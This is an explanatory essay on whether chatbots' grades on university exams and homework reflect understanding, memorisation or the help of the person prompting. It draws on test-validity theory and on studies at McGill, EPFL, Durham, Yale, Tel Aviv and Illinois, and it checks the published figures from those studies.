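# Do language models' scores on university exams and homework measure understanding or skill in prompting?

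## What is an exam score supposed to show, and what changes when a chatbot sits the exam?

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that replies to text with text. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that a person can exchange a series of messages with. Since 2023 researchers have given chatbots university exams and homework, marked the answers roughly as they would mark a student's, and published the grades. The grades have climbed quickly. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) describe the rise in physics in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could not reliably pass an introductory course. Recent models beat human participants on structured Physics Olympiad problems and, on standard tests of physics concepts, outscore the average undergraduate who has already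 been taught the material.

A student's B in mechanics is evidence that she can solve problems of this kind, including ones that were not on the exam. Whether a chatbot's B is evidence of the same ability depends on how the researchers ran the test and what the exam's designers assumed about the people who would take it.

### How a chatbot sits an exam

The prompt is everything the model receives as input, including the exam question and any instructions, examples or hints that somebody adds. In an unassisted run, the model gets each question as students get it, and the examiner grades its first answer. In an assisted run, a person rewords the question, gives a hint or a worked example, points out an error, or allows another attempt.

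Suppose an exam question is about a block sliding down a ramp, and the model leaves out friction. Without help, it loses the marks. If the person at the keyboard types "have you considered friction?", the model produces a correct solution and regains the marks. The higher grade depends on a hint from someone who already knew that friction mattered.

The two kinds of run can be hard to tell apart, because somebody has to put the exam paper into a form the model can read. *HumBEL* (2023) describes giving language models a clinical language test designed for people. Some models of that time were better at continuing a passage than at following instructions, so the researchers used only certain parts of the test, adapted some of those to a text-only form, and tried more than 70 variations of prompt and settings. Current chatbots need much less of this, but it is still useful to judge any change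 to the exam paper by whether it gives the model information about the answer. Telling the model which column of a table matters gives it such information, while typing out the table from a scanned page does not.

### Validity belongs to the interpretation

Testing specialists use the word validity for whether a score means what people take it to mean. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the American test developer Educational Testing Service, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test itself, because scores depend on who is responding and in what setting as well as on the questions. Textbooks often say that "a test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure", which makes validity sound like a feature of the exam paper.

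Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this into a procedure in which one states the claims to be based on a score, then checks whether the evidence supports them. More ambitious claims need more support. Evidence for an interpretation of a score also does not automatically justify a use of it. For example, a vocabulary test may be excellent evidence of a person's vocabulary but a poor reason to admit them to medical school.

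The quality of an exam is therefore not enough to justify a chatbot's grade on it. Cook and Hatala (2016) write in *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer for medical educators, that validity evidence strictly applies only to the purpose, context and group of learners for which it was collected. Evidence from second-year physics students, for example, applies only to such students. Some theorists disagree and treat validity as a property of the test itself. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this dispute in *Measurement to Meaning*, a framework for evaluating AI systems, and side with Messick's tradition, which the main professional bodies in testing also endorse. The dispute probably matters little for chatbots, since even on the rival view one would have to show that whatever produces a student's score also produces the model's.

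A test's construct is the ability or knowledge it is meant to measure, such as the ability to apply Newton's laws to unfamiliar problems. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so examiners infer it from answers. Messick described two ways this inference goes wrong.

Construct under-representation occurs when a test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. For example, a chemistry course may aim to teach students to plan and carry out an experiment, but examine them with multiple-choice questions on definitions. Construct-irrelevant variance is the variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. Messick's examples include a reading-comprehension passage that some pupils already know well, which inflates their marks for reading. Irrelevant factors can also lower marks, as when a history exam is written in dense prose and some candidates know the history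 but read slowly. Messick thought both problems were present to some degree in every assessment.

Which skills count as irrelevant to a test is open to argument. Messick observed that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge but a legitimate part of a test of some broader "mathematical power". The same applies to prompting skill, meaning a person's ability to get better answers from a model through what they type. It is noise in a thermodynamics exam, but it may be what the teacher wants to grade in a course on programming with AI tools.

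### From a mark to a claim about a student

Take a student who scores 72 out of 100 on a thermodynamics final. To get from that number to a decision about her, her department relies on a chain of inferences, which Cook and Hatala lay out following Kane:

1. **Scoring.** The 72 reflects the quality of what she wrote. A careless marker breaks this link.
2. **Generalization.** She would have scored about the same on a different paper from the same syllabus.
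3. **Extrapolation.** Her performance in the exam hall reflects what she could do outside it, say with a real heat pump.
4. **Decision.** That level of performance is a sensible basis for letting her into the next course.

Kane offered these four as examples. Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024), in *The interpretation-use argument*, point out that language testers routinely add a step called explanation between generalization and extrapolation. This is the inference that the candidate did well because of the trait the test was designed to measure. Any claim about what a student knows depends mostly on this step. In the entropy example, it is the inference that she got the question right because she understands entropy, not because she memorized the model solution.

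Each step needs a general statement that justifies moving from the evidence to the claim. Raymond and colleagues, borrowing from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, call this a warrant. Here the warrant is something like "students who solve these problems unaided generally understand the material". It has exceptions, such as a student who saw the exam questions in advance. Teachers accept the warrant because of ordinary facts about people, which exam regulations seldom mention because every candidate shares them.

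A student cannot memorize thousands of past papers with their solutions, so for most students the easiest way to pass is to learn the method. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) notes that language models train on collections of text orders of magnitude larger than anything a person takes in, including more practice material and old tests than a person could memorize. The essay concludes that human intelligence tests have no validity at all for machines, which goes further than its argument allows. The presence of similar material in the training data shows that a model could have answered a particular question from memory, but not that it did. Still, recall is a plausible explanation for a model's answers, whereas a teacher can nearly rule it out for a student facing a long and varied paper.

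Students also sit the paper without having seen it, and exam halls exist largely to guarantee this. *What is the right way of assessing AI?*, by the assessment company No More Marking, argues that nobody can infer anything from a candidate's score if the candidate brings in the answers, reads the paper the night before or pays a stand-in. A model's training data may have included the questions or their answers, a problem known as contamination. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published in the newsletter AI Snake Oil in 2023, gave an early example. GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, regularly solved easy problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces if they dated from before September 5 of that year, but solved none from after September 12. A person who had learned to program would not have shown such a sudden drop, though the result concerns only one old model.

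Exams also rely on how people learn. Students usually prepare through lectures, problem sheets and many wrong answers, and people who learn this way tend to acquire related skills together. Someone who can do a hard integral can almost certainly add fractions, so the examiner need not check. This is why a three-hour paper can stand in for a year's syllabus. No More Marking cites the Harvard testing scholar Daniel Koretz's view that a score is a small sample of behaviour, useful only for the conclusions it supports about a larger domain. A model may not have the same combinations of skills as a student. AI Snake Oil adds that memorization is a matter of degree, since a model that has never seen a question has almost certainly seen similar ones, and may get by with shallower reasoning than a student would need. How far this holds for today's reasoning models, which work through a problem at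 length before answering, needs to be tested and also depends on what one means by understanding.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, generalize the point. Strap a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm and it may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. In the same way, they argue, a test calibrated on people will return a score for a language model, and to read that score as the human trait is an error until somebody has validated the test again for models. The condition they want checked is called measurement invariance. If $X$ is the score, $\xi$ the level of the trait and $g$ the group that a test taker belongs to, the test is invariant when

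$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\ g) = F(X \mid \xi = y),$$

where $F$ is the distribution of scores. In words: among test takers with the same level of the trait, it makes no difference to the spread of scores which group they come from. A maths exam full of wordy problems fails this condition for weak readers. An exam whose solutions were in the training data fails it for a model.

Their main worked example, though, is a personality inventory, which has no correct answers. A correct solution to a mechanics problem is correct whoever wrote it, so even without any proof of invariance, a high mark on a mechanics exam shows that the model can produce correct solutions to those problems. Separate evidence is needed to show that the model also has the broader competence that the same mark would indicate in a student. Test design raises a further difficulty. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for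 Large Language Models* (2023) observes that human tests serve to tell humans apart from one another. Examiners therefore have little reason to include questions that every student would get right, and a model might get some of those questions wrong.

### Three claims people rest on a chatbot's grade

Much of the disagreement about chatbots and exams comes from people using one grade to support quite different claims.

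When someone claims that a model has an ability, Salaudeen and colleagues advise asking first whether the claim concerns something directly measurable, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular textbook, or a construct such as mathematical reasoning. In their example, a system solves Mathematical Olympiad problems. It is a modest leap to conclude that the system can also do textbook linear algebra, but a much larger one to conclude that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Expert reasoning also involves common sense, adaptability and awareness of one's own thinking, and Olympiad scores provide little evidence of these. A fair test of an ability needs questions the model has not seen, enough variety to cover the construct, and no help that gives away part of the answer. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks, the standard question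 sets for comparing models. More than half had a contested definition of what they measured or none at all, and slightly under half had no reported validation of the construct.

A teacher usually has a different worry, that a student could get this grade without learning anything. Here the test should copy the student's situation, with whatever models, notes and web access the student would have, and as many attempts as the student would bother to make. Contamination is not a flaw in this test, because a student who hands in a solution the model reproduced from its training data still gets the marks. Help is acceptable if somebody who has not learned the material could give it. That includes "Check your answer" but rules out the remark about friction if the student has never grasped when friction matters. Whether the model understands anything doesn't matter for this claim, which is about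 whether students' marks still carry information. Cook and Hatala accordingly count the prevention of cheating as part of the evidence for validity.

The most ambitious claim is that the model could do the related job. When OpenAI announced in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored around the 90th percentile on the bar exam, many people speculated about the future of lawyers. AI Snake Oil replied that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, and that professional exams overweight subject knowledge, where language models are strong, and underweight practical skills. The New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4’s Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* quotes a researcher who found that GPT-4 did worst, compared with practising lawyers, on the essays, the part of the exam that most resembles their daily work. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, but without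 evidence connecting the exam to the job, even full marks would show only how well a model does on bar exams.

One way to connect exam scores to job performance is to compare them with records of the job. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) does this for MedQA, a set of exam-style medical questions, using real clinical notes and the accompanying decisions. No More Marking suggests a simpler method, which is to give the model a probationary period, as an employer would. In either case, the model should have the tools and human colleagues that the job would provide, so any success would be partly due to the colleagues.

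If a chatbot scored 95 on a published past paper without help, that would be strong evidence that a student could submit its work and do well. It would be weaker evidence that the chatbot understands the subject, and weaker still that it could replace an engineer.

### What could have produced the grade

If a chatbot earns a B and nobody has said how, the grade has several possible explanations. The model may understand the material, in whatever sense a program can. The grade may instead reflect the knowledge of the person typing, who noticed that the model had left out friction and told it so. The two may have done together what neither could have done alone, as when a student who cannot derive a formula sees that the units are wrong, and a model that can derive it then corrects the slip. Or the grade may come from the test itself, through a leaked question, a clue in the answer options,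 or a marking scheme that gives credit for the standard layout of a solution.

These explanations can all be partly true of the same B, and researchers can't tell them apart from the grade alone. To do that, they can compare a model's scores on new and published questions, or its scores when experts and novices prompt it. They can also test the model on the same questions with and without a person's help, as a study at McGill University did for a single course.

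## What happened when a chatbot took one course with and without a teacher's help?

In *Can ChatGPT Pass An Introductory Level Functional Language Programming Course?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT all the homework and both exams from the autumn 2022 term of a second-year programming course at McGill University in Montreal. ChatGPT did the work first without help and then with the kind of help a teaching assistant offers in office hours. The researchers ranked both sets of marks within the class of 314 students. ChatGPT still ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, so the marks don't show how current models would do. The study is still useful because it compares unassisted and assisted runs on the same questions, in enough detail to trace where the extra marks came from.

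### The course and the unassisted run

The course teaches functional programming, a style in which programmers build programs from functions that take and return values rather than from steps that change stored data. Students write in OCaml, a language in which every expression has a type, such as "integer" or "function from integers to integers". The compiler, which translates the code into a form a machine can run, rejects a program whose types do not fit together. An automatic grader marks the homework by running it on test cases, so code that fails to compile scores zero however close it was to a solution.

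Each of the ten weekly homework sets counted for 3% of the grade, the midterm for 20% and the final for 50%. The homework had 31 questions in total. Early questions asked for things like binomial coefficients, while in the last two sets students built parts of an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) for a toy language called MiniCaml.

In the unassisted run, the researchers pasted in each question as students had received it, including any hints, and copied ChatGPT's code into the grader. Because ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts, the researchers asked each homework question five times and averaged the scores. Teaching assistants marked the exam answers using the same rubric they had used for the students.

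The researchers chose the 2022 questions because they believed ChatGPT's training data ended before 2021. But some of the questions had earlier versions. Hameer and Pientka (2019), in *Teaching the Art of Functional Programming using Automated Grading (Experience Report)*, describe homework from an earlier year of the course that included a password-protected bank account and a parser for arithmetic, and they planned to build up a stock of assignments to reuse. ChatGPT scored 100 on the 2022 bank account and zero on the 2022 parser, so the existence of older versions alone does not explain its marks.

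Without help, ChatGPT got full marks on 16 of the 31 homework questions. Several of these were on topics that students usually find hard, such as functions that take other functions as input, or lists that the program computes only as far as needed. When Geng and colleagues asked it to trace, call by call, a function it had just written for reversing a list, it did so correctly for a list of three numbers. They took this as a sign of some understanding, but warned that such traces were not always reliable.

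### Four kinds of help

The researchers then tried four ways to improve the answers that had lost marks. They reworded questions, gave hints in plain language, showed worked examples, and supplied test cases (sample inputs with the outputs a correct program should produce). They often combined these methods on a single question.

A multiple-choice question from the midterm shows what a hint looked like. The question defined a list of five functions that add 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to a number, and a second list in which each function adds a further 2. It then asked what one function from the second list does. ChatGPT chose "adds 3", although its own explanation (add 2, then add 3) came to 5. The helper told it that the answer was wrong, that the list contained functions, and that OCaml counts list positions from zero, which a student needs to know to pick out the correct function. ChatGPT then correctly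 chose "adds 4".

One question concerned two programs that count how often a colour occurs in a tree. The first, `count`, returns the number of occurrences, while the second, `count'`, adds that number to a starting total called `acc`. Students had to prove by induction that the result of `count` plus `acc` always equals the result of `count'`. ChatGPT's first attempt failed to identify the correct base case, the simplest tree, where the argument starts. The helper then showed it the worked example, a complete proof about two other tree functions from a course tutorial, and told it to try again.

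The second attempt had the right layout, with a base case, an induction hypothesis and a step from smaller trees to larger ones. Geng and colleagues describe its reasoning as logical and clear, but the proof they print contains a false step. For a tree with two branches, $b_1$ and $b_2$, it arrives at

$$(\text{count}(b_1) + acc) + (\text{count}(b_2) + acc)$$

and declares this equal to $\text{count}(b_1) + \text{count}(b_2) + acc$. That counts the running total twice, and the two expressions are equal only if the total is zero. The first attempt contained the same slip. The example had taught ChatGPT what a proof in this course should look like without correcting the mathematics. On the only proof question in the final, the mark rose from 15 to 20 out of 20. If the printed proof is the one the teaching assistants marked, they gave full marks to an argument with a hole in it.

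ChatGPT received test cases mostly for homework questions on which it had nearly succeeded. With them, its score rose from 92.6 to 100 on a question about Lucas numbers, for example, and from 86.7 to 100 on one about derivatives. The test cases were more help than they may seem, because students had to write their own as well as the functions. According to Hameer and Pientka, when the course first adopted the grader, students often complained that it did not show them the expected output for a test they had failed, so they had to work it out themselves.

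### Church numerals and Charles numerals

The rewording that made the most difference changed only one name. A Church numeral, named after the logician Alonzo Church, represents a number as a function. The numeral for three takes an operation and a starting value, and applies the operation three times. If the operation is "add one" and the starting value is zero, the result is the ordinary number 3. The third homework set included writing a function that converts Church numerals to integers this way.

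By convention, a Church numeral takes the operation first and the starting value second. The McGill instructors had swapped the two, and the question stated their definition. For a numeral called `n`, the correct answer was `n 0 (fun x -> x + 1)`, which supplies zero first and the "add one" function second. ChatGPT wrote `n (fun x -> x + 1) 0`, which is correct under the usual definition, but the code did not compile because the course's definition made it supply a function where a number is required. ChatGPT scored zero on both questions in the set.

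The researchers then changed "Church" to "Charles" throughout and left the definition as it was. This time ChatGPT put the zero first.

The definition gave the same information about the order of the two inputs in both wordings, so ChatGPT's first failure can't have been a plain inability to work with the swapped order. The name is the likelier cause. "Church numeral" is a standard term with a standard solution, whereas "Charles numeral" has no textbook answer, so ChatGPT had only the definition to work from. Luck is a weaker explanation here than for other questions because the original zero was an average over five attempts.

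Whether the zero was fair depends on what the question was meant to test. If it was meant to test programming with functions, the name added an unrelated difficulty, and the zero understated what ChatGPT could do. But following a definition that goes against one's habits is also a large part of learning to program, and a student who wrote the usual version from memory would have got the same compiler error. If the question was meant to test that skill, the researchers removed a difficulty that belonged in it. The zero is probably best read as an accurate record of what ChatGPT did with the question as set, but poor evidence of what it could do. Renaming also didn't fully solve the problem. The score on the first question in the set rose only to 66.7, while the score on the second reached 100 after the helpers also supplied test cases.

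Other models of ChatGPT's time had the same weakness. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a test that redefines a familiar symbol, for example by setting π to 462, and then asks for π's first digit. In more than half of the model families tested, the smallest model beat chance but the largest did not. The problem has since nearly disappeared from the best models. In *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, Wu and Xiao (2026) tested models on 1,244 questions of this kind. GPT-6-astra followed the stated definition on 99.8% of them and GPT-5.6-terra on 95.0%, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so on only 63.0%.

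### The marks

Geng and colleagues report the exam marks and ranks below. The homework averages and course totals are reconstructed from their question-by-question scores, assuming that all questions within a homework set count equally.

| | Weight | Unassisted | Assisted | Rank unassisted | Rank assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 30% | 64.4 | 78.2 | 271 | 233 |
| Midterm | 20% | 74.5 | 79.5 | 225 | 155 |
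| Final | 50% | 64.4 | 81.0 | 170 | 121 |
| Whole course | 100% | 66.4 | 79.9 | 220 | 155 |

The teacher's help raised the course grade by about 13 points. More than 8 of these came from the final, about 4 from the homework and 1 from the midterm.

Most of the gain came from a handful of questions. ChatGPT gained 24 marks on the final, 13 of them on two questions for which the helpers had shown it a worked example. One was the proof. The other was about substitution, the rule for replacing a variable in an expression with something else, and ChatGPT's score on it rose from 0 to 8 out of 8. On the homework, about 85% of the improvement came from three questions on which ChatGPT had scored zero: the two on Church numerals, and one on finding the inputs that make a logical formula true.

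Of the nine homework questions that had scored zero without help, six still scored zero with it. One required students to write a parser using continuations, which are functions that specify what a program does next. The other five came from the MiniCaml sets and included evaluating expressions, working out their types, and writing a program to perform substitution. On the exam, one worked example had been enough for ChatGPT to get full marks on a substitution question, so it seems ChatGPT could carry out the procedure after seeing it done but could not program it. Help also made no difference on two questions on the final, where ChatGPT stayed at 7.5 out of 13 on identifying the types of expressions and 4 out of 12 on subtypes.

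The remaining failures were concentrated in the theory of programming languages, especially reasoning about types. In *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course*, Zhang, Pientka and Si (2026) ran nine later models on the same term's homework without hints. That area was still the weakest, even though the best of them reached the top grade on 70 to 74% of the problems.

### Which run earned the B-?

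The paper's abstract reports that ChatGPT earned a B- and ranked 155th out of 314, and its introduction puts the grade at 67%. The rank comes from the assisted run and the 67% seems to come from the unassisted one, though a reader would naturally take the grade and rank to describe the same run.

The weights of the course make this easy to check. Without help, the total is

$$0.3 \times 64.4 + 0.2 \times 74.5 + 0.5 \times 64.4 \approx 66.4,$$

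and with help it is

$$0.3 \times 78.2 + 0.2 \times 79.5 + 0.5 \times 81.0 \approx 79.9.$$

McGill University's *Grading and Grade Point Averages (GPA)* defines a B- as 65 to 69%. On that scale, the unassisted total is a B-, and the assisted total is on the border between a B+ and an A-.

This is a reconstruction, and the published figures are inconsistent. One table gives the final as out of 140 marks for the unassisted run and out of 145 for the assisted run. The midterm total is 74.5 in one place, but the question scores listed in another add up to 49.5 out of 80. Geng and colleagues also write that assisted ChatGPT matched or beat the class average on every homework set, which can hardly be true of the tenth, where it scored zero. No choice among the conflicting figures supports the pairing in the abstract, because the unassisted total is always between about 64 and 70 and the assisted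 total is always at least 77.

The actual students' grades also support this. By the paper's count, 119 of them finished with 80 or more and another 131 with between 60 and 80. The student in 220th place was therefore well down the second group, where one would expect a 67, and the student in 155th place was nearer the top. The count also suggests that the reconstructed 79.9 is slightly too high, since a grade of 80 would have ranked around 120th rather than 155th.

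On its own, ChatGPT earned roughly a B- and ranked in the bottom third of the class. With help from people who knew the course, it earned something like a B+ and ranked in the middle. A citation that reports "a B-, in the middle of the class" combines the grade from the first run with the rank from the second.

### What the help was worth

The study's design does not let us treat the 13 points as the value of good prompting. One reason is that only answers that had lost marks got a second attempt. ChatGPT kept its marks for answers it had got right by luck, but could correct those it had got wrong by bad luck, so a second attempt was almost bound to raise the total.

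Geng and colleagues did not test how much ChatGPT's scores would have risen if they had simply asked the same questions again. On some questions, asking again could explain the whole gain. For example, ChatGPT scored 80 without help on a homework question about optional values, with one recorded compilation failure. Four perfect attempts and one failed attempt would give that score. After the researchers reworded the question and added a hint, the score rose to 100, but most new attempts might have scored 100 anyway. Chance is a much less convincing explanation for the gains on homework questions that had averaged zero over five attempts, and those questions accounted for most of the homework gain. The role of chance is harder to judge for the exams because the researchers do not report how much ChatGPT's exam answers varied between attempts.

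The lack of a control also makes it impossible to rank the four kinds of help. The researchers conclude that hints and rewording were the most effective, but they chose the help for each question after seeing what had gone wrong, and often gave two kinds together. A method they used often will appear in many of the successes whether or not it caused them.

The helpers also knew enough to recognize a wrong answer, to see that the trouble with the Church numerals was the order of the inputs, and to choose a worked example with the right structure. Hints like these vary in how much of the answer they give away. The assisted grade does show that ChatGPT could produce work worth about 80% with help from someone who already knew the material, but not that a student who was failing the course could have got the same work out of it.

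The ranks also need some care, because the students did not work under either of ChatGPT's conditions. On homework they could run the grader, read the error messages and try again until they were satisfied. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Different Student Clusters in Functional Programming Assignments*, studied the same course a year earlier and found that this had raised homework grades. Even the group they labelled "struggling" averaged about 73, after nearly three failed compilations for every successful one. Unassisted ChatGPT could not repair its code this way, so its rank of 271st in homework compares its first drafts with the students' final versions. In the exams, nobody told students when an answer was wrong, so the unassisted rank of 170th on the final is a reasonable comparison, but the assisted rank of 121st reflects help that the students did not have.

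Geng and colleagues also estimated how access to ChatGPT would have affected the students' grades, by replacing their homework marks with ChatGPT's and keeping their exam marks. The number of students with a course grade below 60 fell from 63 to 59 with ChatGPT's unassisted marks, and to 56 with its assisted ones. Homework counted for only 30% of the grade, many students already had high homework marks, and the other 70% came from exams they took in person without a chatbot.

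## How much do prompts change exam scores, and do they still matter?

Much of what the McGill helpers typed came from knowing the course. But a student who has been to no lectures can follow most of the popular advice on prompting, such as being polite, telling the model it is an expert, asking it to work step by step, and tidying up the layout.

In 2023 and 2024, changes like these could move a coursework mark by ten points or more. On the undergraduate coursework researchers have tested since 2025, they have usually moved it by a few points, and the best models now lose so few marks that there is little left to gain. A new wording can still turn a right answer into a wrong one, even when the total mark barely changes.

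### The first chatbots

In spring 2023, about 28% of the students in a Yale course volunteered to submit a second set of quiz answers written with OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to *Analyzing ChatGPT's Aptitude in an Introductory Computer Engineering Course* (Deshpande and Szefer, 2023). The instructors used scripts to send the same questions separately to a related OpenAI model. On one quiz, the students' ChatGPT answers scored 100%, while the scripts' answers averaged 60%.

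The most likely reason is that a chat includes the earlier questions as context. "Bubble pushing" is a way of redrawing logic circuits, and ChatGPT interpreted it that way after several questions about circuits. A script that sent the question alone might get an answer about market manipulation. But the quiz was worth only three points, and the students may have retried or corrected some answers, so the missing context may not explain the whole gap.

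Yeadon, Testrow and Peach (2024), in *A comparison of Human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 Performance*, ran a more careful comparison using the 14 plots assigned in a ten-week Python course for physics students at Durham University. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each produced ten complete submissions from the "raw" assignments and ten from an "engineered" version. Three markers graded them blind alongside 50 student submissions. Prompt engineering raised GPT-3.5's average score from 30.9% to 48.8% and GPT-4's from 71.9% to 81.1%. The students averaged about 92%.

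For the engineered version, the researchers cut irrelevant text, restated function definitions more plainly and opened with an explanation of the task. They also explained what each plot should achieve and suggested ways to make it clearer. The course gave marks for clear plots, so those suggestions may have supplied some of what it was testing, and the 9 and 18 points do not come from better wording alone.

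Even in the raw version, the researchers filled in correct answers to the automatically marked parts that came before each plot, converted tables into a form the models could read, and showed where the new code should go. They also reran the models until they had ten usable submissions, discarding blank figures. A student whose code produced no plot would have lost the marks, so 71.9% probably overstates what careless copying and pasting would have earned.

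### What 66% and 85% mean at EPFL

In a much larger study, *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 5,579 text-only questions from 50 courses at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne. They put each question to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in eight ways. The simplest was the question alone. Other versions included answered examples, told the model to answer as an expert, asked it to reason step by step, or had it check and revise its own answer.

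GPT-4 scored 55.9% when given the question alone and 65.1% when asked to reason step by step. A majority vote across the results from all eight prompts gave 65.8%, which the abstract wrongly calls an average. The short request to reason step by step accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the other six prompts added less than a point.

The request helped most on multiple-choice questions. According to the appendix of *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, it raised GPT-4's score on the English ones from 51.8% to 64.4%, compared with a rise from 62.4% to 67.4% on open questions. This is probably because a language model writes its answer piece by piece, so if it begins with "C", it has chosen an answer before doing any working, whereas a normal reply to an open question already contains some working.

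Which prompt looked best also depended on who was marking. GPT-4 graded the open answers, and teaching staff regraded a sample of them. GPT-4 gave 70.9% to the answers it had written with a step-by-step prompt and 67.7% to those it had written with a self-assessment prompt. The staff reversed the order, giving 63.5% to the step-by-step answers and 68.3% to the self-assessment ones. The margins of error are too wide to tell which order is right.

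The most widely quoted figure from the study is 85.1%, the share of questions that GPT-4 got right with at least one of the eight prompts. To see how this differs from 66%, suppose a student puts five multiple-choice questions to a model in three ways each:

| Question | Correct answer | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B |
| 2 | D | D | D | A |
| 3 | A | A | C | C |
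| 4 | C | B | B | C |
| 5 | A | D | D | D |

The prompts score 60%, 40% and 40%. A majority vote gets questions 1 and 2 right, which makes 40%. At least one prompt is right on each of the first four questions, which makes 80%. But to hand in those four correct answers, the student has to see that the single A on question 3 is better than the two Cs, and that the single C on question 4 is better than the two Bs. If she cannot tell and picks one of the three answers at random each time, she can expect

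$$\frac{1 + \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} + 0}{5} \approx 47\%,$$

which is the average of the three prompts. The other 33 points depend on her being able to recognize a right answer. Borges and colleagues are open about this. They present 85.1% as what a user might reach who knows enough to choose the correct answer but not enough to produce it.

Even that may be too generous, because the chance of at least one right answer rises with every attempt, whatever the model knows. Eight random guesses on a question with four options have a probability of $1 - (3/4)^8 \approx 0.90$ of including the right answer. Some results in the appendix seem to show this effect. On 229 multiple-choice questions from one computer science course, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on the majority vote (66.8% to 52.0%), but GPT-3.5 gave at least one right answer to more of the questions (88.2% to 85.2%), probably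 because its answers varied more. GPT-3.5 led on this second measure in 12 of the 35 courses that had multiple-choice questions.

### How much of the effect comes from the scoring?

By 2025 researchers had begun to test popular prompting advice with enough repetition to separate its effects from chance. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School, tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions with four options each. Each model answered every question 100 times under each of four prompts.

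Replacing "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question" changed GPT-4o's success rate on single questions by as much as 61 points in one direction and 63 in the other. Over the whole test, these differences cancelled out, and politeness made no significant difference to its score. Nobody could have predicted which phrase would work better on which question, so a student could hardly learn this as a skill.

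Instructions about answer format had a more consistent effect. Removing them lowered the share of questions GPT-4o got right on all 100 attempts by about 9 percentage points, but did not significantly change the share it got right more than half the time. The instructions seem to have affected how reliably the model answered more than which questions it could answer. Scores depended more on how often the model had to be right for a question to count as correct than on any prompt. GPT-4o was right more than half the time on about 47% of the questions, but right every time on only about 30%.

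Some of the large prompt effects in earlier research came from how computers score answers. A scoring program may search for a fixed pattern such as "The answer is (B)", or skip the written answer and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to each option. If a new prompt leads the model to phrase its answer differently, the program can miss a correct answer. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions with twelve prompts. It compared this kind of scoring with scoring by a second language model, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

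The most striking case was Gemma-2, a small Google model, on a set of school science questions. With mechanical scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over twelve prompts; a range of 1.7 points would fit. On a mathematics test whose scoring program could recognize equivalent expressions, the two methods agreed closely.

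Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their evidence is good for total scores, but their own human check shows that the conclusion does not hold for single answers. People read the answers to 50 questions from each test under all twelve prompts. On 27% of the questions, the model answered correctly under some prompts and incorrectly under others. Mechanical scoring cannot have caused these differences, because people judged the answers.

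### A course by copy and paste

The request to work step by step raised scores by 9 points at EPFL but made no significant difference at Tel Aviv University. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures*, Gabay, Maoz and colleagues (2025) asked each of 200 past exam questions five times with the request and five times without it. Scores had plenty of room to rise, since GPT-4o got 57% of the multiple-choice questions right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62%.

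Gabay and colleagues suspect that the developers had already built such instructions into the models. A simpler explanation is that the plain prompt also let the model write out its working. In both conditions, the model first solved the question at any length, and a second message then asked for only the answer. Reasoning models work through problems this way whether or not the user asks them to.

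Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025), in *The Lazy Student's Dream*, looked at a whole course. They gave the free version of ChatGPT about 115 pieces of work from a third-year aerospace course on control systems at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, as taught in autumn 2024. The idea was to imitate a student who makes as little effort as possible. They uploaded screenshots of the questions, typed them out in simplified notation, or put the relevant lecture notes in front of them. They also compared single attempts with repeated ones. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

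| | Screenshot, one attempt | Typed, one attempt | Typed, repeated attempts | Lecture notes added, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework, multiple choice | 89.5 | 91.2 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| Homework, numerical | 82.4 | 84.2 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| Midterms | 85.3 | 86.7 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| Final, written part | 83.0 | 83.8 | 84.6 | 86.5 |
| Project code | – | 56.2 | 57.6 | 58.5 |
| Project reports | – | 62.8 | 64.9 | 65.8 |

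ChatGPT scored a point or two higher when the researchers typed out the question instead of giving it a screenshot, and another point or two higher when they added the lecture notes. Repeated attempts added 1 to 4 points. The kind of work made far more difference, with ChatGPT scoring about 30 points higher on the midterms than on the project code, regardless of how the researchers entered the questions.

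The study is best known for finding that ChatGPT scored 82.24% overall, against a class average of 84.99%, both a B. That score comes from the last column, where ChatGPT had lecture notes and repeated attempts, so it counts as assisted in the sense used here. On the homework, ChatGPT could see on the course website whether an answer was right, as any student could. On the exams, the researchers asked it follow-up questions about the mathematics, which students don't get during an exam.

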